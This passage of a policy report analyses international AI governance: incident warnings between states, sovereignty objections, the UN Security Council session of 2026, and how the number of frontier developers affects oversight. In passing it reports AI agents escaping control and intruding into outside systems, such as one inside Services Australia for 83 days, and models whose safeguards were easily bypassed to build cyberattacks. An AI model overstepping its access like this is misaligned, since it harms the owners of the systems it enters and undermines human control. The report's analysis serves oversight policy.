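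Bessent said on 10 November that a new dialogue in Shenzhen would also cover ways to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global AI rules on the same trip, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

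The reported results are limited. The most specific is the agreement that military decisions should involve humans, which Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement, but BigGo is a news aggregator and "minimum guardrails" is vague. It remains unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue Bessent had announced, or whether anyone settled the channel's threshold, staffing and response.

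Even a perfect channel between these two countries would not have helped Australia. Bilateral alerts make sense for incidents that could start a conflict between the two powers, but a victim in another country needs a rule that covers every state.

### Two models for warning other states

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a good model for such a rule because it requires little of states. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. States adopted the convention that September, and it entered into force in October.

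The duty applies when an accident causes, or may cause, a cross-border release that could matter for another state's radiological safety. The state where the accident happened must then do the following.

1. It notifies at once the states that are or may be physically affected, directly or through the IAEA, and also notifies the agency itself.
2. It gives the nature, time and exact location of the accident.
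3. It follows up with what it knows about the cause, the material released, the weather and its own protective measures.
4. It answers requests from affected states for more information.

Each party also names a contact point that must be available at all times. The IAEA passes information on but does not manage the accident. No inspector decides whether a state was negligent, which probably helps explain why governments agreed so quickly.

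An AI agreement could copy most of the rules for reporting nuclear accidents. A host state would have to warn any state whose systems an agent had entered or was likely to enter, and give the time, the systems affected and the method of entry. But the nuclear rules are easier to apply, for two reasons. Neighbouring states can detect radiation with their own instruments, so a government gains little by staying silent, whereas an agent's intrusion can go undetected, as it did for 83 days at Services Australia. The operator of a nuclear plant also knows roughly where the wind will carry the fallout, while an AI developer may have to search billions of old agent runs to find out whom its agents have affected.

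Computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which help organisations deal with attacks and software flaws, could carry the messages. Most countries have a national one. The first began work at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers. Separate teams communicated badly when another worm spread the next year, and in 1990 they founded FIRST, a worldwide forum that now has more than 700 member teams.

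Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) can already contact each other outside office hours and have procedures for handling confidential information. They label each message to show how widely the recipient may share it, ranging from named individuals to the general public. They also work fast because they rely on trust more than on law. This reliance on trust is a weakness when a company doesn't want to disclose an incident, since a national team usually cannot force a foreign developer to share information. Political conflict can also divide the network, as when the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

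EU cyber security law shows how to combine a legal duty to report incidents with these teams. Under the NIS2 Directive, an important organisation that suffers a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. If the incident concerns other member states, the authorities must inform them without undue delay. However, the directive mostly binds the victims of attacks. For AI, the same duty should also fall on the organisation whose agent carried out the attack, since it may be the only one that knows about it.

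Under a worldwide rule like this, OpenAI would have told the American and Australian national teams within a day of its discovery. The American team would have had to make sure the warning arrived, and Australia would still have run its own repair. The arrangement needs a common form, a list of contacts and a law in each host state, but no new international organisation with powers over companies. The United States would also give up little compared with inspections or licensing, since it would have to reveal what an agent has done but not how a developer built it.

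### When the weights are public

These measures work best when the developer keeps control of the model. If a developer or a thief publishes the model's weights, nobody can switch off the copies. The publisher can remove the download, and large hosting platforms can refuse to carry it. Cloud providers can scan their servers for a known model's digital fingerprint, but even a little further training by a user changes the fingerprint.

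Once a model is public, containment is mostly impossible, and every state has to handle repair. Suppose users discover that a public model is very good at exploiting a flaw in hospital software. The software's maker can write one patch for the whole world, but each country has to get its own hospitals to install it, replace stolen passwords and watch for intruders. A hospital that takes a month to install the patch stays exposed for that month, whatever the model's host state does.

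Poorer states face the greatest difficulty here, since even most of the countries in the World Internet Conference's survey lacked stable arrangements for emergency response. International help can include shared descriptions of how a model attacks, tested patches, and access to strong models that find flaws before attackers do. Developers could contribute as a condition of publishing weights, much as OpenAI has offered credits to Australia after the event. But the decision to release still belongs to one host state, and no one can contain the model after release. That is a reason to warn other states before a risky release as well as after an incident.

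### Whether alerts are dangerous

An alert can reveal to the sender's rivals that a developer lost control of its agent, and perhaps how capable the agent is. It also describes a hole in the victim's defences. If the hole is in widely used software, a government that learns of it early could use it to attack others before the software's maker has a patch.

Sending information in stages deals with much of this. The first message can contain only what the affected state needs to protect itself: which system was affected, when and how, and whom to contact. If other users of the software are at risk, its maker should receive the technical details at the same time, and everyone else can receive them once a patch is available. Investigators can publish the wider lessons months later. Some exposure is still unavoidable, because removing every detail that could help an attacker may leave the victim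 with too little information to respond.

More seriously, the recipient may read an alert as an admission of attack. A Chinese official who hears that an American agent is inside a power company's network has no easy way to know that nobody sent it there deliberately. A government could also break in on purpose and blame a rogue agent when caught. An alert cannot prove that an intrusion was unintended, but the sender can make its account easier to believe by sharing the agent's assigned task and the logs of what followed. If the developer had routinely deposited cryptographic fingerprints of its logs with a third party, it could also show that nobody had edited them since.

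Staying silent is also risky, because the victim may find the intruder unaided and draw a worse conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that admitting an incident does the sender 10 units of harm, in embarrassment and lost secrets, while being caught after saying nothing does 100. The sender then expects less harm from silence whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. This suggests that countries good at detecting intruders will get voluntary warnings, while those bad at it, which need warnings most, are the least likely to receive them unless a rule requires it.

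Warnings also have to reach the people who will see the event. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia and other countries. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the alarm passed. Regular drills would be an inexpensive way to find such failures early. Each side would send a test alert at an unannounced hour and measure how long it takes to reach the right engineer.

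## Sovereignty and national-security objections to international oversight

A sovereignty cost is the freedom of decision, secrecy or advantage that a state loses by accepting international authority. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, gives the standard account of these costs. Telling another government about an escaped agent reveals little, but letting outsiders inspect data centres or rule on a company's models could impose a high sovereignty cost on the host state.

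Abbott and Snidal describe agreements by how binding they are, how precise they are and how much authority they delegate. Hard law is strong in all three respects, and an agreement becomes softer as it weakens in any of them. The Basel bank standards, for example, are precise but not binding, while the Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no inspectorate. Sovereignty costs are lowest when a state only promises to act in a certain way in particular circumstances. They rise when it accepts outside authority over important decisions, and are highest when an outside body comes between the state and its own citizens or territory. Delegation causes most of the sovereignty costs that governments fail to foresee, because a body that interprets a rule may apply it in ways its founders never intended.

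### Losing democratic control

Voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but not the staff of an international agency. This matters more for AI than for aircraft because people use general-purpose models to write, work and get medical advice, so a body with power over the models could influence much of domestic policy. Some of the governments negotiating the rules also censor speech at home. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized burdensome regulations, vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’*.

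A legislature can limit this loss by approving the treaty, writing its rules into national law and keeping the right to leave. Democratic control of frontier AI is also already weak, since company executives decide what to train and Australians cannot vote any of them in or out. But a parliament that approves a treaty once cannot debate every later change to a compute threshold, and if the threshold has to change every few months, the officials who revise it are in effect making law.

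### Exposing military and commercial secrets

Anyone who copies an AI model's weights has the whole product, and no government can take it back, whereas a nuclear inspector cannot walk out with a reactor's plutonium. Inspections can also be used as cover for spying, and American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence services had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq this way. China would have reason to fear the same from American inspectors, and the United States from Chinese ones.

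Most forms of oversight don't require anyone to hand over model weights, and confidentiality-preserving checks could let inspectors verify a data centre's workloads without reading their contents. These methods protect commercial secrets better than military ones. The chips that train a chatbot can also run classified work, and an accurate chip count alone would show a rival how much computing power the armed forces could use in a war.

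### Holding back while a rival cheats

An agreement with identical terms for the United States and China can still bind them unequally. An American company that broke the rules would have to worry about courts, journalists and its own staff, while a Chinese company that cheated with its government's help would have less to fear from all three. The United States might therefore comply with an agreement that China could violate.

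If the United States paused AI development under an international agreement and a rival secretly continued, the harm to the United States would depend on the size of its lead. Suppose both countries develop AI at the same pace when they are not holding back. If the United States is six months ahead, takes three months to detect the cheating and needs two more to restart its own work, it will still be a month ahead. If detection takes six months, it will be two months behind. Better verification reduces this danger, and some precautions are worth taking whatever a rival does. Testing American models, for example, also protects American hospitals. The risk of cheating remains a strong objection to limits on research and military software, which are the hardest to verify.

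### Capture and delay

In an international body where every state has one vote, a large majority of members would have no frontier AI developer. These members could vote to make the few states that host developers share their technology. Rival states could also fill the body's technical posts with officials loyal to them. Even if every official were honest, a slow bureaucracy would be dangerous because its rules might be out of date before they took effect.

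States can protect themselves from capture with weighted votes. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, where the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. However, vetoes make delay worse. If each of 29 members independently had a 90% chance of supporting an urgent change, all of them would agree only about 5% of the time, while at least two-thirds would almost always agree. Real governments influence each other, but they face the same dilemma. A body that nobody can capture will often be unable to act, so it is safer to give it tasks that can wait.

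### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

President Trump raised these objections at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said that his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice and that he would not stifle its growth. Earlier that day, Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the leading countries to share information about emerging safety risks and had called for a multilateral framework to manage them.

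The Security Council met the next day in a session convened by France. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that it was the council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers included the head of Hugging Face, which had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents in its own systems over five days. The table combines accounts from Xinhua, the Associated Press (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could*) and The News International (2026, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*).

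| Speaker | Proposed | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Sharing the benefits of American AI with allies and partners | A pause in development; any new global governance structure |
| Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador | Shared global governance; open-source cooperation; public oversight of companies | "Digital hegemony" by major powers |
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel | A common definition of AI incidents and shared reporting; agreements that promote AI that is safe by design | The companies' claim that they cannot slow down |
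| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | Building systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow bans; evaluation and verification; common tests and a notification system | Concentrating AI's power in one company or country |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did; more open-source tools | Keeping increasingly capable AI entirely behind closed doors |

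Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He had rejected centralised international control in the same chamber a year earlier (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The breaches of 2026 therefore seem to have barely changed his view of international authority.

Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI like nuclear power, according to Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI like* (2026). National regulators license nuclear plants, so this comparison does not imply a world licensing authority. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told Council members that AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He was more willing to recommend policies in the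 speech than in the Panel's first report.

Altman and Amodei asked for safeguards that would bind their own companies, though common standards would also bind their competitors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on* that Amodei considered misuse and loss of control serious enough for the Security Council, not only for economic or technology ministries. Neither executive's main proposals required an international body that could stop a company from releasing a model. They mostly wanted shared tests, warnings and narrow promises, which would limit a state's authority much less.

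Other governments were divided over who should make the rules. France wanted states to write them together within the UN. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when the United Kingdom leads the G20 in 2027. Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should set controls nationally and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the Trump administration as isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. More governments, including Russia's, share its position on the narrower question of international authority.

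### American objections vary by function

The United States is more open to cooperation than these speeches suggest. At an Atlantic Council event on 1 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But according to Nextgov, he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He said the conversation was continuing and the administration had not decided how to proceed.

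American behaviour fits this distinction. The United States belongs to the international network that studies how to test models, and within days of Trump's speech it agreed to an incident channel with China. Neither arrangement lets a foreign official overrule an American one. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the administration objects mainly to delegation and less to limited promises between governments.

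That leaves room to negotiate a common incident form or a test method, but probably not an international licensing agency. Even these limited forms of cooperation are insecure, because governments can usually abandon minor commitments with little consequence. An administration willing to leave the WHO could also leave a testing network.

### China's position and its new organisation

China presents itself as a supporter of global rules, but it also defends sovereignty. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes "the house rules of a few countries" in cyberspace and calls it unacceptable for any state to impose rules on others unilaterally. At the September meeting, Fu said that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force states to take sides. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and developing countries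 to have a larger voice, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for humans to keep the final decision over military uses.

Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026) reports that Fu raised the subject again on 24 November, telling the Security Council that China opposed using technological superiority to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs. He also warned against stretching the idea of national security to build technological barriers. Both complaints fit American chip controls well.

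China risks little by supporting UN rules in general terms. Neither speech, as reported by Xinhua, offered to open Chinese developers to foreign inspectors, and Xinhua, as a Chinese state agency, would have had reason to publicise such an offer. China's preference for the UN may be sincere, but it also suits China's interests, because China can expect sympathy from many developing countries there and would have no vote in a small group of chip suppliers.

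China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 to promote joint innovation, narrow the gap in access to AI and coordinate governance. It has 29 founding signatories and gives China a forum of its own. Fu describes it as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invites other countries to join. Its aims would let it train officials, share models or write standards, but do not give it the power to inspect companies or approve their models. Members should therefore give up little sovereignty by joining.

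The greater concern is that rival forums will divide AI governance. Fu warned that exclusive blocs could split technical standards and make systems incompatible. If his organisation's members adopted one set of safety tests and the American-led groups adopted another, developers might choose the easier set. Some Americans, including Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, instead treat Chinese diplomacy on AI rules as a threat to the American position. If they are right, staying out of international forums is a poor defence, because it lets China write more of the rules.

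The organisation could still be useful if it concentrated on access and training, which many of its likely members want most, and accepted test methods developed elsewhere. Accepting those methods would require China to recognise work by a measurement network to which it does not belong.

### Sovereignty without a frontier developer

Most states worry instead that a foreign government could cut off their access to AI models. The US Commerce Department's licence order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, covered access by any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so everyone lost access to the models for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses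 and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

In the same month, Prokerala reports, Helberg urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, instead of trying to build every layer of the technology at home. Cost supports his argument. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, a country that matched the frontier today would need a training budget 8 to 43 times as large in three years to keep up. But a country that relies on American models has no say over the next licence order.

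Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several partial remedies. Dependent states could negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, build shared regional capacity and keep open-weight models in reserve. These states should also train specialists and fix ordinary security weaknesses, which still account for most successful intrusions.

The open-weight reserve is useful but imperfect. In July 2026, British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten with their safeguards switched off. A model that is good at attacking can also help defenders find weaknesses, so a state that fell back on K3 would have recovered a good part of what it lost, but it would have depended on a Chinese developer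 for the next version.

The position of these states supports a reply to all four objections, which is that refusing to cooperate also reduces a state's sovereignty, because foreign AI can harm a state that has no say in its development or testing. Abbott and Snidal's sovereignty costs cover what a state gives up by agreeing, so a government also needs to count what it has already lost by not agreeing. Australia kept its full legal independence in June 2026 and still had a foreign company's agent inside its health statistics service. A treaty that obliged host states to monitor agents and warn victims would have taken almost nothing from Australia and given it a right it lacked.

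The reply applies to the United States as well, though less strongly. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations in 2025. American law applies to Anthropic, but it cannot make a Chinese developer test an open-weight model before publishing it. The K3 testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The US government can influence such releases only through pressure or agreement.

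However, signing a treaty does not guarantee a say. If China ignored its obligations, the United States would have accepted limits and gained little. A host state may also think that its lead in AI protects it better than any agreement could. The reply is therefore weakest for the United States and China, whose consent matters most, and strongest for states without developers, whose consent is easiest to get.

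### Devices that limit what states give up

Negotiators have several ways to reduce sovereignty costs, and each also weakens oversight in some way.

| Device | Example | What the state keeps | What oversight loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | The UN's Scientific Panel may only assess research on non-military AI | Control over every subject not listed | New dangers may fall outside the mandate |
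| National-security exclusion | The United States may keep sensitive sites out of some nuclear inspections | Military and intelligence secrets | A state can relabel civilian work as military |
| Controlled access | Chemical weapons inspectors may find equipment covered and computers switched off | Commercial and military secrets unrelated to the inspection | Evidence may be under the covers |
| Withdrawal clause | Members can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice | A way out if circumstances change | Others cannot rely on the promise for long |
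| Joint rules, home enforcement | ICAO writes aviation standards and states apply them | Authority over its own companies | Results depend on each state's competence and honesty |

A national-security exclusion is especially risky for AI. The United States can exclude military sites from its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency without doing much damage, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already allows it to have nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that exempted every defence project would leave out some of the most dangerous models, and a company could train a model for the military and sell it later. A better exclusion would cover particular information rather than a whole site. For example, inspectors might stay out of a classified building while the country still included the building's chips in its declared total.

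Controlled access needs a similar limit, because a cheating state could otherwise hide everything behind claims of confidentiality. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that restricts inspectors' access must make every reasonable effort to answer their concern in another way. Similarly, a data centre's owner could refuse to show its code but rerun a sample of its work on computers that both sides trust.

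The right notice period for withdrawal depends on how quickly the other parties could respond. A state that gives notice can buy chips and prepare a training run before its obligations end. Three months' notice would give the others about as long to prepare as one frontier run takes, which may be too little if they have shut down their data centres. The 12 months in MIRI's draft treaty are safer for those who stay, but a government that fears being trapped will like them less. An agreement that expires unless members renew it could also reassure such a government, but its future would be uncertain before each renewal.

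Joint rules that each country enforces at home seem the most useful arrangement overall, because they leave coercive decisions with a government that citizens can remove. They do little to stop one country from holding back while its rival does not, so rules between rivals also need some outside checking.

### Which functions cost the most

The ranking below orders the functions by how much sovereignty states would give up, from least to most. It is a judgement based on Abbott and Snidal's distinctions and assumes a fairly strong international version of each function.

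| Rank | Function | International version | What a host state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident response | A duty to warn affected states | Some embarrassment and facts about what an agent did |
| 2 | Testing | Shared methods and acceptance of foreign results | Some control over methods, and some secrecy |
| 3 | Compute oversight | Shared chip records and customer checks | Secrecy about strategic hardware, and some sales |
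| 4 | Red lines | Binding prohibitions | The freedom to do something, perhaps before a rival does |
| 5 | Verification | Foreign inspectors and monitoring equipment | Control over who enters its most sensitive sites |
| 6 | Licensing | An international body that can refuse a company permission | The final decision about its own developers |

Testing raises stronger sovereignty and security objections than warnings do, because results can reveal the capabilities of a country's best models, but each government still decides how to respond. Compute oversight raises even stronger objections, because chip records reveal military potential as well as commercial activity.

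Red lines are the hardest to rank, and their fourth place is a rough average of very different prohibitions. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would require most governments to give up almost nothing, because they have already renounced the weapons. A ban on training above a compute threshold might require the leading states to give up more than inspections would.

A security service might well object most to international verification, since it exposes the sites and methods that the state most wants to hide. This section ranks the objection to licensing higher because an international body that refused a licence would replace a government's decision about its own citizens and companies, the kind of delegation that reduces sovereignty most in Abbott and Snidal's account. Inspectors only report what they find, and the government can still decide what to do about its developer.

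International oversight also burdens some states far more than others. A state with no frontier developer could accept all six functions and have almost nothing for inspectors to visit or licensors to refuse. A large General Assembly vote for strong oversight would therefore be weak evidence that the states it would burden most were ready to accept it.

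## How the number of frontier developers changes the division

International oversight would most burden the states that host frontier developers, and there are very few of them. The number of developers largely determines how much there is to oversee, while the number of host states determines how many governments have to agree. If ten developers are in one state, its legislature can bind all of them, and people abroad who could be harmed depend on it to do so. If two developers are in rival states, the governments have to negotiate, because neither can bind the other's company and each fears falling behind if it holds back.

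### Counting developers and host states

Both numbers depend on how far behind the leaders one draws the line.

| Where the line falls | Developers | Host states |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the best public models | 3: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 1: United States |
| Adding makers of leading open-weight models | 8: also Amazon, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi | 2: also China |
| Adding the best developer elsewhere | 9: also Mistral | 3: also France |

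Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places in the October index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models. The highest score was 58. Google came next with 50, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. Mistral makes the best model from outside the United States and China, but that model trails open models from four Chinese developers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

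These are minimum counts. Meta and xAI also train large models in the United States, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China.

The number of developers will probably grow faster than the number of host states, because new developers need chips and most chips go to the same two countries. But a country can also become a host state if a foreign company has its main data centres there.

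### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

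The lag seems longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the frontier, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores behind this estimate come from only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

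Whether open models are catching up overall is unclear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimated lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones but 4 to 6 on public ones. One possible reason is that developers can train, deliberately or not, on public questions.

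Even the longer estimates leave little time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model had strong abilities of the same kind, and that simple techniques got round its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

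Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but outside testers also found the model dangerous. In an offline experiment described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but users had not yet received, an approach that failed against Chrome.

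A law that covered only the best models would have applied to Anthropic in April but not to Z.ai in September. Its threshold would rise as the best models improved, even though a model that can break into a browser stays dangerous after better ones appear. If the threshold is instead a fixed level of danger, the number of developers above it tends to rise. Eventually almost anyone can reach that level, since Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

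Frontier rules could even shorten the lag. If American developers had to hold every new model for 60 days and their Chinese competitors kept their present pace, Kimi's 93-day lag would shrink to 33 days. The real effect would probably be smaller, because followers learn partly from the leaders' published models.

Frontier rules can give defenders several months to find and fix vulnerabilities, which is worth having if somebody uses the time. CAISI, the American government's testing center, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, though it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when Z.ai released it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already made restrictions on the strongest hacking models pointless, which seems too strong given this gap.

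### More developers mean more chances of a lapse

In a hypothetical example, each developer has an independent 5% chance each year of a serious lapse, such as losing control of an agent that does lasting damage. With n developers, the chance of at least one lapse in a given year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Developers | Chance of at least one lapse in a year | Each developer's chance, if the total is to stay at 14% |
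|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 79% | 0.5% |

If the number of frontier developers grew from three to thirty, each would have to be about ten times as safe to keep the total risk the same. Oversight that is good enough for a few developers can therefore be inadequate for many.

The 5% figure is invented, and the other assumptions are too optimistic in some ways and too pessimistic in others. Lapses are unlikely to be independent, because developers use similar training methods and software. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both broke into outside systems during tests in the same summer. Clustering makes a year with no lapses more likely, but it also makes simultaneous lapses more likely, which would leave responders less time for each one.

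Developers also differ. A newcomer may have few safety staff, while a leader's lapse may do more damage because its model is more capable. Competition could make all of them less careful. If ten developers each had a 7% chance instead of 5%, the combined chance would rise from 40% to 52%. The calculation also leaves out people who download a model and misuse it, and they may soon be a larger danger than the developers.

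### More host states mean more agreements

If every pair of host states needed its own agreement, n states would need n(n − 1)/2 agreements, which is 1 for two states, 10 for five and 45 for ten. Changing a compute threshold shared by ten states would then take 45 amendments.

This example, also invented for this report, somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because some pairs of states may have nothing to settle and later agreements can copy earlier ones. If the other nine states each dealt only with the United States, nine agreements would be enough, but the United States would have a great deal of control, and France and China, for example, would have no agreement with each other. One treaty could replace all 45 agreements, but all ten governments would have to accept the same text.

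The states would also have to keep to their agreement. No court can force a state to remain in a treaty, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett looked for treaties that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In his model, such a treaty kept only a few members when cooperation would have achieved a lot, and could have many only when it achieved little more than they would have achieved separately.

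Extending the earlier two-state model to ten identical states shows why. Suppose each unit of care is worth 1 to every state, including the one that provides it. A state acting alone chooses 1 unit. Members of a group of k states count the benefit to the whole group, so each chooses k units.

| Members before one state decides | Its payoff if it stays | Its payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
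| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With no agreement each state gets 9.5, so all ten would gain a great deal from a full treaty. But a state that left would gain even more, because the other nine would still supply 9 units each. The largest group that no member would gain by leaving has three states. Barrett's own model is more general and allows larger groups in some cases.

The result depends on assuming that the states are identical, that their efforts add up, and that a state that leaves still enjoys what the others provide. It also assumes that the remaining members respond only by taking slightly less care, and that they cannot pay a state to stay or punish it for leaving.

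Larger groups can stay together if those conditions change. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and every UN member eventually joined. Limiting access to chips or markets to members could similarly encourage states to join an AI agreement. A warning network also gives states a reason to stay if its members receive warnings that outsiders do not. Barrett's result is therefore most worrying for restraints that require states to give up a lot, such as limits on training, and much less worrying for incident reporting. It also matters little while there are only two or three host states, since a small group can include all of them.

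### Four possible distributions

The table shows how the division of work might change. It assumes that governments are willing to cooperate where they have a reason to.

| Case | National | Bilateral or small group | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host state | Testing, licensing, verification that developers comply, limits on training | Compute oversight with chip suppliers | Incident warnings; bans on the worst uses |
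| Two rivals | Testing, licensing | Limits on the race, verification, chip records, a direct incident channel | Incident warnings to everyone else; bans on the worst uses |
| A handful | Licensing decisions, classified tests | One treaty for minimum licensing standards, shared tests, chip tracking, training limits and inspectors | Incident warnings; bans on the worst uses |
| Wide diffusion | Licensing of sales, prosecution of misuse, repair, tests of open models | Oversight of the largest computing clusters | Common test methods, incident warnings, bans in every state's law, audits of states |

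**One host state.** The United States could license all three leading developers without any other state's consent. With no rival government to suspect of racing ahead, it would have little need for inspections between states. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that Washington has little interest in an AI treaty because it could do most of what it wanted through its own institutions. But other states would still suffer from its mistakes. They could use access to their markets to put pressure on it, and in theory the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines and Taiwan could withhold chips. At a minimum, they would need a universal duty to warn victims.

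When two rival countries have frontier developers, each government can test and license its own, but limiting the race between them requires a bilateral deal with some outside checking. Kerry and colleagues argue that no wider consensus on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree. Leicht expects bilateral deals to be narrow and to follow shocks. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel within months of the summer's breaches, which fits his prediction.

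The United States and China host all eight developers in the second row of the first table, so a bilateral agreement on testing models before anyone publishes their weights would also cover both the leaders and the main open-weight developers, which American law cannot do. China might refuse, since open models spread Chinese technology abroad. Other countries would not take part in the talks, and some would lose free access to models they rely on.

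If France, Japan and South Korea also came to host frontier developers, the five host states would need ten bilateral agreements, so a single treaty would make more sense. They could accept each other's unclassified tests and share one inspectorate, while each kept the final decision on licences. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies. A treaty that included both the United States and China could go only as far as those rivals allowed, though allies could still agree to more among themselves.

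Leicht cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent. Talks succeeded only once Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. Five powers accepted limits on their battleships, then competed to build cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Japan had accepted a smaller battleship fleet than Britain or the United States, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. A limit on training compute could fail in the same way if developers turned to better algorithms and the state with the smallest allowance became dissatisfied with it.

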